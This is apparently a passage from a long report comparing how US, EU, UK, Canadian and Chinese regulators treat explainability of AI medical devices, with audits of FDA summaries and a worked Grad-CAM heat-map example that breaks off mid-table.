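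The summary does not identify which features of the ECG lead to a positive result. It also omits how many recordings the manufacturer excluded or the software rejected as poor quality. It labels the training hospitals A and B and the test hospitals A to E. These letters may only be placeholders, but if A and B are the same hospitals in both sets, two of the five test sites were also training sites, whereas FDA generally recommends testing at new sites. The manufacturer states, however, that the datasets were independent.

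The comparison with the predicate contains a more serious mistake. The table lists a sensitivity of 87% for the new device and 82% for the older one, but the 87% comes from data used during development. On the independent test data, the new device's sensitivity was 84%, which reduces its apparent advantage from five percentage points to two. The numbers are invented, but manufacturers may well copy the layout, and a summary that discloses every figure can still mislead someone who reads only the table.

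ContaCT's real summary, from 2018, includes the 60-millimetre rule, so its readers learn more about the device's logic than anyone learns about the Disease X model's.

### What real summaries contain

Most real summaries fall far short of FDA's example. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examines the summaries of 691 devices. Of these, 323 omit the study design, 368 the sample size and 564 the number of sites. Only 31 describe the demographics of the people studied, and only six report a randomised trial. The median sample size, where given, is 300.

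Recent summaries are not much fuller. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 168 devices that FDA authorized in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of the summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity, which the researchers consider an improvement on earlier years.

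*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) is an audit of summaries for explainability and five other principles from FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline for AI in health care. Salih, Díaz and colleagues collected 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025, searched them for keywords and set aside 586 that contained no relevant evidence. Seven researchers then gave each of the remaining 519 a yes or no on each principle. For explainability, a yes required an interpretable output or some insight into what the model used, such as a heat map or a highlighted region.

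| Principle | Summaries with evidence, out of 519 |
|---|---|
| Robustness (e.g. repeatability, tolerance of noisy data) | 299 (57.6%) |
| Universality (e.g. tests at several institutions) | 174 (33.5%) |
| Usability | 136 (26.2%) |
| Fairness (e.g. results by patient group) | 130 (25.0%) |
| Traceability (e.g. logs, origin of data) | 43 (8.3%) |
| Explainability | 18 (3.5%) |

No summary had evidence on all six, and 128 had none on any. Only five used the word "explainability". Including the 586 discarded summaries lowers the share with evidence of explainability to 1.6%. The share with usability evidence fell from 36.2% in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025, which is discouraging if user testing is supposed to make up for opaque models.

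The explainability count may be too low. The keywords that Salih and colleagues list include "explainable" and "interpretability" but not "heat map", so they could have missed a summary that described an explanation feature in other words, although they also checked summaries with no keyword matches by hand. Their scoring standard also differs from FDA's requirements, so a manufacturer can score zero on explainability without breaking any FDA rule.

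### Missing from the summary, or from FDA's files?

When a summary omits information, FDA may have received it without publishing it, or may never have received it. Audits of public documents can't show which happened, and Salih and colleagues warn against treating missing evidence as proof of non-compliance.

FDA often has the details of how a model was built but withholds them from the public as trade secrets. For example, FDA had ContaCT's workflow diagram and removed it from public view. The same is probably true of sample sizes when the manufacturer submitted a clinical study, because a reviewer can hardly judge a sensitivity of 90% without knowing whether it comes from 30 patients or 3,000. Without a clinical study, as is common in 510(k) submissions, there may have been no patient sample to report.

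In the draft, FDA accepts that manufacturers working from old records may not know patients' race and ethnicity. It asks them to explain why this information is missing and why the data are good enough without it. That explanation could appear only in the confidential file, while the public sees a blank.

Lui and Wang (2026) point out in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that these summaries are among the few regulatory texts that hospitals, patient advocates and researchers can routinely read. They suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that a summary can contain a lot of technical detail but little that these readers can use.

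FDA most likely never received evidence on explainability. It has no general rule that devices must explain their outputs, and even in its draft guidance it asks manufacturers to test explanation features only if they choose to include such features.

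## What EU law requires: the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act

Like FDA's rules, the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), adopted in 2017, doesn't require a device to explain its outputs. The AI Act of 2024 goes further by requiring manufacturers to make AI devices transparent enough for hospitals to interpret their output. But this duty starts only in August 2028, and the European Commission has proposed that the Act no longer apply directly to medical devices.

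### The Medical Device Regulation

Annex I of the MDR lists safety and performance requirements for devices. Section 17 covers software, and section 23 covers labels and instructions. Annex II lists the contents of the technical file. None of these parts mentions explainability in the 2017 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

Section 17 requires manufacturers to design software for "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". An opaque algorithm can meet these requirements. Repeatability means that the same scan gives the same result each time, which is normally true of a neural network once it is trained. Tests can establish reliability and performance. Section 15 adds that diagnostic devices must be accurate enough for their purpose, and that the manufacturer must state the limits of that accuracy. Manufacturers of software for phones must also take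 account of the screen's size and contrast. Neither section requires manufacturers to show the reason for a result.

Manufacturers must develop software "in accordance with the state of the art", which could come to include explainability. If nearly every maker of stroke software offered a well-tested explanation feature, a notified body could reasonably ask the next applicant why its product had none.

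Manufacturers must give users instructions they can readily understand. These must cover the device's intended purpose, its performance and its remaining risks. Where relevant, they must also enable a doctor to brief the patient about warnings and limitations. If lay people use the device, the manufacturer must reduce the risk that they misinterpret a result. Where appropriate, it must also give them a way to check that the device is working, and a warning if it has failed to produce a valid result. The check and the warning help them judge whether to trust a reading, but don't explain how the device produced it.

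The notified body gets more information. Annex II requires the manufacturer to describe the device's "principles of operation" and "mode of action", any novel features, the software's design and development, and the evidence that it works. The mode of action of a drug-coated implant is chemical, but the manufacturer of a neural network can describe its architecture and training and usually can't explain how the network distinguishes a clot from a shadow. Notified bodies do certify neural networks, so they evidently accept the general description.

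Notified bodies don't read every file, however. For class IIa and IIb devices, they must examine the file of at least one representative device per category or group before issuing a certificate. MDCG 2025-6, a non-binding FAQ from the committee of national device authorities and its AI Act equivalent, describes this practice (MDCG, 2025). A manufacturer of several similar AI products may therefore get some of them to market before anyone outside the company has studied their documentation.

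### What notified bodies ask

Team-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) shows what an AI manufacturer can expect when a notified body does look. It is a questionnaire that the European association of notified bodies published with its German counterpart. Manufacturers don't have to follow it, and the questions reflect what the notified bodies consider best practice. Most of them concern data, testing and risk management. A few concern explanation:

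- Has the manufacturer evaluated how far the results rest on causal relationships?
- If it didn't choose a simpler and more interpretable model, why not?
- Has it considered showing which features drove an individual result?
- Has it considered working out how much a feature would have to change to alter the result?
- Has it assessed the risk that users overlook or misunderstand an explanation?

Team-NB cites only technical standards for the first and last of these five questions, and no laws or standards for the middle three. A manufacturer that answered "no" to all five could expect objections, but it would not obviously be breaking the MDR.

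The question about simpler models is the hardest, because the manufacturer must defend its choice of an opaque one. It can probably do so with test results. Epic, for example, could cite the higher AUC of its second sepsis model.

Team-NB labels the question about causes "explainable AI", but explanation methods show what a model relied on, which need not be a cause of what it predicts. For example, an accurate explanation of Epic's first sepsis model would have listed antibiotics, because the model relied partly on them, even though they don't cause sepsis.

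Team-NB intends the questions about individual results mainly for tabular data, such as laboratory values. Most AI devices on FDA's list analyze images, so if the European market is similar, these questions are least relevant to the most common products.

In the usability part, notified bodies also ask whether the manufacturer has assessed if users "blindly trust the product or check the results". This question may be more useful than any of the others. A manufacturer could measure automation bias directly by showing doctors a set of cases in which the software is sometimes wrong and counting how many errors they catch. Team-NB does not prescribe a method or a pass mark, so notified bodies might also accept a much weaker answer.

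### Which devices count as high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, including the MDR. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. A system can also be high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring.

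A medical device's MDR class largely determines whether its AI is high-risk under the AI Act. Under MDCG's FAQ, AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk because a notified body has to assess them. Ordinary class I software is not high-risk, and neither is software that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's in-house rules. A hospital that builds its own sepsis model therefore avoids duties that a company selling the identical model would have to meet. MDCG acknowledges the possible risks of in-house AI and promises more guidance.

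*EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the Act's requirements apply in addition to the MDR's. The manufacturer, which the Act calls the provider, owes some of these obligations to the authorities and others to the deployer. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, usually a hospital or clinic.

### The technical file, the instructions and human oversight

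Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the technical documentation required by Article 11 must contain. The manufacturer has to describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, the data and the test results. It must also assess which technical measures hospitals need to help them interpret the output. The manufacturer doesn't have to know why a neural network flagged a given scan, and the fuller description in FDA's draft guidance doesn't require that either.

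The manufacturer can put all this in the same file as its MDR documentation. The file goes to notified bodies and authorities, not to the public. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. In July 2026 the EU extended this option to somewhat larger companies.

A company that supplies an AI model for a manufacturer's high-risk system must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the manufacturer needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

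Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest in EU law to a duty to explain a device's output. Manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", describe its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

The words "where applicable" weaken this requirement considerably. On a natural reading, a manufacturer whose product has no explanation feature has nothing to describe. Users can also interpret an output without knowing how the system produced it. For example, a stroke specialist can interpret an alert if the instructions state that it isn't a diagnosis and how often alerts are false.

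MDCG reads the law more strictly. According to its FAQ, transparency and explainability are "binding obligations" for high-risk devices, and manufacturers must ensure that deployers can understand "the logic, limitations, and behaviour" of the AI. If "logic" means the path from a particular scan to a particular alert, no manufacturer of a deep neural network could comply. The wording of Article 13 doesn't support such a strict rule, and MDCG notes that only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations. Still, national authorities endorsed the FAQ, so a cautious manufacturer may add a heat map whether or not it is useful.

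The Act also requires that the instructions be given to the deployer, who, MDCG warns, is not the same as the "user" under the MDR. The user is the doctor looking at the screen. A hospital's IT department could therefore receive excellent instructions that no doctor reads.

Article 14, on human oversight, deals with the people themselves. The manufacturer must design the system so that whoever oversees it can, as far as appropriate:

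- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Article 14 is unusual for a law in naming automation bias. But being aware of a bias doesn't protect people from it, and the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that doctors must catch. MDCG treats oversight as one of several risk controls, to be applied in the usual order: first make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, then inform the user. It also points out that intervention can be dangerous. For example, interrupting a highly autonomous surgical robot during a critical step could leave the patient worse off.

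Oversight also depends on training, and the EU has lowered its training requirements. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they only have to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

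### The patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people their own right to an explanation, but it covers few medical devices. Under the current text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system if the deployer based a decision on the system's output and the decision had legal effects or affected the person to a similar degree. The person must also consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

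The AI Act's right to an explanation covers only systems listed in Annex III. Most medical AI is high-risk through Annex I instead, so a patient whose cancer the software missed would usually not qualify.

Emergency triage is the most likely exception. Annex III includes systems for sorting emergency patients, and such software can also be a medical device. In its FAQ, MDCG concludes that Annex I "alone should prevail" when the two overlap. Patients would lose the right to an explanation if that applied to every part of the Act, but MDCG was answering a question about conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a product before sale. The EU wrote the rule into law in July 2026, but only to the extent of settling which assessment procedure the manufacturer follows. The right to an explanation under Article 86 depends on whether Annex III lists the system, and the amendment does not remove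 triage devices from that list. On the wording alone, I think the better reading is that patients sorted by these devices keep the right.

Other software is harder to classify. ContaCT's US device type has "triage" in its name, but the software sorts scans for a specialist and doesn't decide which patient a hospital treats first. A court could rule either way on whether Annex III covers it.

Even where the right applies, the hospital only has to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, not how the model weighed the patient's data. For example, it could answer that the software put the patient in the second most urgent group, that a nurse agreed, and that the patient's pulse and breathing were the main reasons.

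Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, interprets this as referring to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to information about automated decisions.

The Court of Justice spelled out that right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might help to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it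 to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the customer may see.

That suggestion describes the same kind of explanation as the bank's advice in Günther and colleagues' loan example, which was true of the model but still liable to mislead the applicant. The ruling also has limited reach in medicine, because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and a doctor usually makes the final decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, however, the Court treated a credit score as a decision where a lender relied heavily on it. A hospital that follows a triage score almost automatically could face the same argument.

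### The timetable

Under the original AI Act, the duties for medical devices that are high-risk through Annex I would have started on 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems that are high-risk through Annex III, the duties start on 2 December 2027. The regulation doesn't specify which date applies to a triage device that falls under both annexes.

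Article 86 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation did not postpone it. But the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the right probably has no practical effect before then.

If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the starting date, that model is exempt from the new requirements as long as its design doesn't change significantly. MDCG had assumed in its 2025 FAQ that each unit counted separately. Under the exemption, a company that launches its software in July 2028 could sell it for years without complying with Article 13, but would have a reason to put off improvements that significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, which could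 affect a lot of hospital software if public hospitals count as public authorities.

Notified bodies that already assess medical devices can also check the AI Act's requirements, under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

### Should the AI Act apply to devices at all?

In December 2025 the European Commission published a plan to simplify device law, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023). It would move the MDR from Section A of Annex I of the AI Act to Section B. Articles 11, 13 and 14 of the Act don't apply directly to products in Section B, so the Commission would have to carry any such requirements over into device law.

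The proposal would also revise the rule that assigns software to risk classes. If a product drops to class I, it no longer needs a notified body and therefore stops being high-risk.

In the July 2026 regulation, Parliament and the Council moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. They required the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. As a compromise on medical devices, they told the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit AI Act duties because another product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission may limit the duties in Articles 11, 13 and 14, among others, provided that overall protection doesn't fall.

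Device manufacturers argue that the two laws make them duplicate work on risk management, quality systems and documentation, and that notified bodies are already overstretched. The European Parliament and Council partly agreed, finding the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The TÜV association, which represents German testing companies, opposes removing devices from the Act's direct scope, arguing that device law doesn't deal with AI's particular risks. Its members include notified bodies, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but MDCG also says that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems.

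The manufacturers have a good case on paperwork but a weaker one on Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, because the MDR does not require outputs to be interpretable and never mentions automation bias. However, those articles are so loosely worded that removing them might change few products.

### What manufacturers disclose today

FDA publishes a summary for most of the AI devices it authorizes. The EU requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, which leaves out most AI software. But the MDR requires manufacturers with a website to publish safety and performance information there and keep it up to date.

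*A Trustworthy AI Reality-Check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 CE-marked radiology products for transparency. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. The documentation often lacked information about training data and the limits of safe use. The sample is small. A low score doesn't prove a breach of the MDR, because the researchers devised the scoring themselves and the missing details may be in the confidential technical file.

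Published studies can fill some of the gaps. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 CE-marked products and found none for 64 of them. Only 18 had evidence of a possible clinical impact. In a follow-up study of 173 products, Antonissen and colleagues (2025) found peer-reviewed evidence for 66%, up from 36%. A hospital that wants to buy a product without such evidence has to rely on what the manufacturer tells it.

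### Who is entitled to what, and from when

| Provision | Recipient | Content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR Annex I, section 17 | Notified body, as evidence in the file | Repeatable, reliable software that performs as intended | May 2021 |
| MDR Annex I, section 23 | Users, and patients through them | Purpose, performance, risks and limitations | May 2021 |
| MDR Annex II | Notified body and authorities | Principles of operation, software design, validation | May 2021 |
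| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | People subject to solely automated decisions | Procedure and principles actually applied to their data | May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 11 and Annex IV | Notified body and authorities | General logic, design choices, data, test results | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act Article 13 | Deployers, such as hospitals | Interpretable output, accuracy, risks, any explanation features | 2 August 2028 |
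| AI Act Article 14 | People who oversee the device | Means to understand, question, override or stop it | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on Annex III systems, probably including triage devices | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect before 2 December 2027 |

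## What regulators outside the US and EU ask for

The UK, Canada and China don't require a medical device to give reasons for each result either. All three have published non-binding advice that touches on explainability, and the UK and Canada wrote part of theirs with the FDA. China's advice is the most distinctive because it asks manufacturers for extra analysis if their algorithms are opaque.

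### The shared principles

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) wrote the ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021) with the FDA and Health Canada. Most concern data, software engineering and testing. Under Principle 7, developers of models that work alongside a person should address "the human interpretability of the model outputs" and focus on how well the person and the model perform together. Principle 9 lists what users should be told, including "the basis for decision-making when available".

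The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators coordinate their rules, adopted its own version of the principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call the two sets of principles "practically identical", but they differ a little on explanation. IMDRF dropped "human interpretability" from principle 7 and added "user understanding of the model outputs and limitations" and the "potential for overreliance". A manufacturer can measure both additions by testing users, but there is no agreed test for whether a model is interpretable.

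IMDRF also changed principle 9, which now says users should receive the basis for an output "to the extent possible" rather than "when available". The new wording may be slightly stricter, because a company that never tried to build an explanation feature can truthfully say that no explanation is available, but would find it harder to say that none was possible.

Neither version defines explainability. The three agencies defined it in a later joint text, *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), which MHRA and Health Canada both published. They define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device "is clearly communicated to relevant audiences". This information includes the device's logic, meaning "how an output or result was reached" or the basis for a decision. They define explainability as the degree to which that logic can be put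 in terms people can understand.

Under these definitions, explainability is one part of transparency, and manufacturers may leave it out. The agencies include logic only "when available" and describe sharing it as valuable when it is also easy to understand. FDA endorsed this position in June 2024 but left logic out of the definition in its 2025 draft guidance.

### What an applicant would do differently

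Neither set of principles legally requires an applicant to do anything differently. The agencies offer the 2024 principles as "considerations", and IMDRF calls its ten principles a "call to action" to standards bodies and regulators.

A company that followed these principles anyway would probably change its testing more than its software. Viz.ai's main accuracy study tested ContaCT on its own. Under principle 7, a company with a similar product would also test specialists using the alerts, ideally including some wrong ones to see how many they catch. Under principle 9, it would tell users about the 60-millimetre rule, since that part of the logic is available, and describe the artery-finding step in general terms. FDA's draft already recommends most of this, so a company with a thorough US submission would have little to add.

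### Less explanation, more testing

IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) is more specific about how opacity might affect a manufacturer. IMDRF advises companies to consider a simpler model if explainability is critical where the device will be used. If they choose a less explainable one, there may be "a higher expected level of clinical evaluation", though IMDRF doesn't say how much higher. It says the extra evidence is needed "to gain clinician trust", but the evidence would be at least as useful for exposing errors.

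IMDRF prefers model inputs with a biological rationale. For example, a model that predicts premature birth might use the mother's age, body mass index, earlier premature births and certain infections. If the scientific evidence for an input is incomplete, IMDRF suggests that the manufacturer may be able to compensate by testing the model on a wide variety of datasets.

Manufacturers should also justify their choice of model, but the justification can be simple. In IMDRF's example, a developer explains that it chose a convolutional neural network over a random forest, which combines many decision trees, because the network is better at recognising images. This justification doesn't make it any easier to understand how the network reaches its results.

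The draft also contains a security argument for explainability that FDA and EU discussions mostly lack. If an attacker corrupts the training data of an opaque model, the manufacturer may mistake the damage for natural drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change. The manufacturer may even conclude that the model still meets its specifications.

IMDRF's terminology is less helpful because it describes interpretability in two conflicting ways. It takes its definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which uses "explainability" for the mechanisms behind a system's operation, such as how stroke software finds a clot, and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output, such as an alert. But IMDRF then restates interpretability as users' ability to "comprehend how the device arrives at its outputs", which is close to NIST's definition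 of explainability. A manufacturer that promises an "interpretable" device should therefore say which meaning it intends.

IMDRF describes the framework as neither regulation nor guidance, and says it doesn't imply that national rules are converging.

### The UK's Project Glass Box

MHRA went further than FDA in describing opacity as a gap in the rules. Its *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme roadmap*, last updated in June 2023, states that current device requirements do not adequately consider whether people can interpret AI and how this affects safety. Project Glass Box was meant to fill this gap by setting out how opacity leads to problems of safety, effectiveness or quality, and by developing guidance on making models transparent enough to reproduce and test. The guidance would also explain how interpretability relates to usability.

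The MHRA planned to produce best-practice guidance and to support outside work on standards for trustworthy AI. The guidance would describe how an uninterpretable model might affect the performance of the human-AI team and consider ways to judge whether a device is interpretable. The roadmap marks the 2021 principles as delivered, but not the guidance or the standards work. Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI* later described the project as still "in process".

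MHRA has since published the 2024 transparency principles and a workshop report on the same subject. Neither replaces the planned guidance, because the principles don't explain how to judge interpretability and the report is explicitly not MHRA policy.

MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes practical difficulties discussed at a virtual meeting of regulators, clinicians, companies and academics in March 2025. The meeting was part of MHRA's AI Airlock, a programme that uses real products to study regulatory problems. Participants agreed that different people need different explanations. Regulators benefit from a global explanation of how the model behaves across all its predictions, while clinicians benefit from a local explanation of its prediction for a particular patient. Some participants warned that too much detail can lower confidence and too little can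 lead to blind trust. The group wanted MHRA to consider separate explainability criteria for each type of user, and suggested a standard template for written explainability statements.

They tried out these ideas on OncoFlow, which suggests cancer treatments. One of its models extracts information from a patient's records and another matches the patient to treatments, using sources such as clinical guidelines and trials. OncoFlow displays the steps that led to each suggestion. Participants thought this a useful starting point for the clinical team, but only if the display makes clear what information is missing. For instance, the record may not include the patient's preferences or home circumstances.

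The workshop was less clear about whether explainability reduces performance. MHRA reports from its earlier work that it is a "myth" that interpretability must reduce accuracy, because simpler models may do just as well. But the report's summary describes an "ongoing tension between performance and explainability", and IMDRF's draft also mentions possible trade-offs. Both views could be right for different products, since a short formula may work well on a few blood results, but nobody has one for reading a CT scan.

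The same report describes BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to applying the main risk-management standard for devices to machine learning. It comes closer than the principles to recommending that a system give reasons for its decisions. Under the guide, an explainable system presents the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand, where possible with the weight given to each. If a system is too opaque to be fully explainable, the manufacturer should justify this and take steps to reduce the resulting risks. The guide is voluntary, and an opaque device can still satisfy it if the manufacturer has a good justification and suitable safeguards.

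### The national commission

The UK's MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new regulatory framework. According to Patient Safety Learning, a UK charity, patients, the public and professionals who gave evidence said that explanations of AI outputs need to be clear.

The commission's main recommendations, published a year later, concern other safeguards. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes staged authorisation, in which new models start under close supervision. It also describes continuous monitoring, a searchable public source of safety information, stronger enforcement powers for MHRA, and telling patients when AI is used in their care. The announcement mentions no duty to explain individual results. The trade publication HTN reports that the commission also called for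 user-centred design and transparency for device users, which could include explanations.

This emphasis fits what the public asked for. In workshops with 78 people, the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, found that participants' top priority was accuracy and that they saw human oversight as an essential condition.

MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (October 2026) accepts all 44 recommendations. It sets out next steps, so it has not yet changed manufacturers' legal duties.

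### Canada

Health Canada published its pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices in February 2025. The guidance covers Class II to IV devices, which need a licence. Applicants should state that the device uses machine learning and address its risks, data, training, testing, clinical evidence and monitoring. Health Canada also asks them to consider how the device performs across sex, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics.

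On transparency, Health Canada's guidance builds on the principles the agency wrote with the FDA and MHRA. A company with an opaque algorithm can therefore rely on test results and labelling in its application, much as in the US. Applicants for class III and IV licences submit this evidence to Health Canada, while class II applicants mostly attest that they hold it.

### China

China's Center for Medical Device Evaluation, which reviews applications for the national regulator, issued a guideline on registering AI devices in March 2022. The guideline classifies algorithms by opacity, as either "white-box" or "black-box". People can relate the features a white-box algorithm uses to existing medical knowledge. A black-box algorithm, such as a deep neural network, extracts its own features, which are hard to relate to that knowledge.

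A manufacturer with a black-box algorithm should analyse which factors affect its performance, and by how much. For software that looks for nodules in the lungs, these might include the make of scanner, the thickness of the CT slices and the size of the nodule. The manufacturer should use the results to write warnings and limits on use into the instructions, such as a warning that the software misses many nodules on thick slices. The guideline also recommends relating the algorithm to existing medical knowledge to make it more explainable.

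The analysis shows when a model tends to fail, but not why. This may be more useful to a doctor than a reason for each result, because the doctor can easily check a scan's slice thickness but not a network's reasoning. The analysis won't help with failures that depend on factors the manufacturer didn't think to test.

### The texts compared

| Document | Legal force | Recipient | Reasons for single outputs? | What may stand in for them |
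|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA, FDA and Health Canada, practice principles, 2021 | None | Users | When available | Tests of the human-AI team |
| MHRA, FDA and Health Canada, transparency principles, 2024 | None | Users, patients and decision-makers | When available and easily understood | Information on performance, data and limits |
| IMDRF, practice principles, 2025 | None | Users | To the extent possible | Tests of the human-AI team, including overreliance |
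| IMDRF, life-cycle framework, 2026 draft | None | Users, and regulators where helpful | No general demand | More clinical evaluation, wider testing |
| BS/AAMI 34971, 2023 | Voluntary guide | Varies by audience | Important factors, where possible | Justification and risk controls |
| Health Canada, pre-market guidance, 2025 | Non-binding guidance | Health Canada and users | No general demand | Test results, clinical evidence and labelling |
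| China, registration review guideline, 2022 | Non-binding guidance | Reviewers, with limits and warnings for users | No, but a link to medical knowledge is recommended | Analysis of what affects performance |

### Who asks for more than FDA, and does anyone enforce it?

China goes furthest beyond FDA, because its guideline calls for a specific analysis of all black-box algorithms. The difference may be modest in practice, since FDA also wants results broken down by patient group, hospital and equipment, and tends to ask more about the data when a model is opaque. But a US reviewer decides case by case whether to ask for more, while an applicant in China knows in advance that a neural network calls for the analysis. The Chinese guideline is written for reviewers as well as applicants, so a company that ignores it can expect questions.

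The UK has planned to ask for more explanation than FDA does, but so far these plans have mostly not become requirements. MHRA did not complete its Glass Box guidance, which, as described, would have given British manufacturers advice on assessing interpretability that FDA has never offered. Canada asks for about as much explanation as FDA does.

There is no publicly known case of MHRA, Health Canada or the Chinese regulator refusing or withdrawing a device because it couldn't explain its results. This is weak evidence that these regulators are lenient, because they seldom publish the questions they ask applicants, and a company that expects a refusal can quietly withdraw its application. Still, a manufacturer deciding whether to pay for an explanation feature has no known example of a competitor being penalized for leaving one out.

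## Heat maps and other explanation features: how they work and whether they help

Most imaging software that FDA has cleared gives users a result without an explanation. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, read the public summaries of 140 clearances from January 2016 to October 2023, which covered 104 AI products for finding or diagnosing disease in medical images. Triage software such as ContaCT made up 59% of the products. Another 19% was detection software, which marks suspicious places on the image, and most of the rest helped clinicians with diagnosis. The researchers also recorded what each product shows besides its main result:

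| Type of explanation | What the user sees | Products |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only a result for the whole image or exam | The largest group |
| Localisation | A box or heat map on the image | The most common type where there is one |
| Description | Words such as "round" | 5 |
| Measurement | For example, a size of 2 cm | 5 |
| Similar case | A comparable image from the training data | 1 |
| Counterfactual | The image, altered just enough to change the result | 0 |

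The first row is so large mainly because of triage software, which may not mark the image.

The localisation category is broad enough to include the boxes that detection software draws around suspected lesions. Such a box is the product's result. It shows a radiologist where to look, but not why the software marked that spot.

Nobody seems to have repeated this count for products cleared since October 2023. Salih and colleagues' audit of more recent summaries suggests that explanation features are still rare. Some developers are working on more ambitious features. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports, with an add-on that traces each answer back to regions of the image. The developers call the add-on's methods "exploratory" and say they have not validated them.

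Research on new products often leaves out explainability. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review from April 2026, covers 20 studies, 15 of which never mention it. Three used heat maps or similar methods only during development. Two showed explanations to users, but neither tested whether the users understood them.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is the explanation method researchers have most often tested with clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, 20 of which used Grad-CAM.

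It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. One filter might respond to sharp edges and another to cloudy patches. The network then combines the feature maps into a score for each diagnosis.

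Grad-CAM takes one of those scores, say for pneumonia, and calculates its gradient with respect to every number in every feature map. The gradient is how much the score would change if that number rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each feature map to get a single weight for the map:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, the sum runs over all the cells, and Z is the number of cells. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and replaces anything negative with zero:

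L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose a network has two feature maps, A and B, with four cells each. The gradients for map A are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so its weight is 0.5. Those for map B are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, so its weight is −0.2.

| Cell | Map A | Map B | 0.5 × A − 0.2 × B | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
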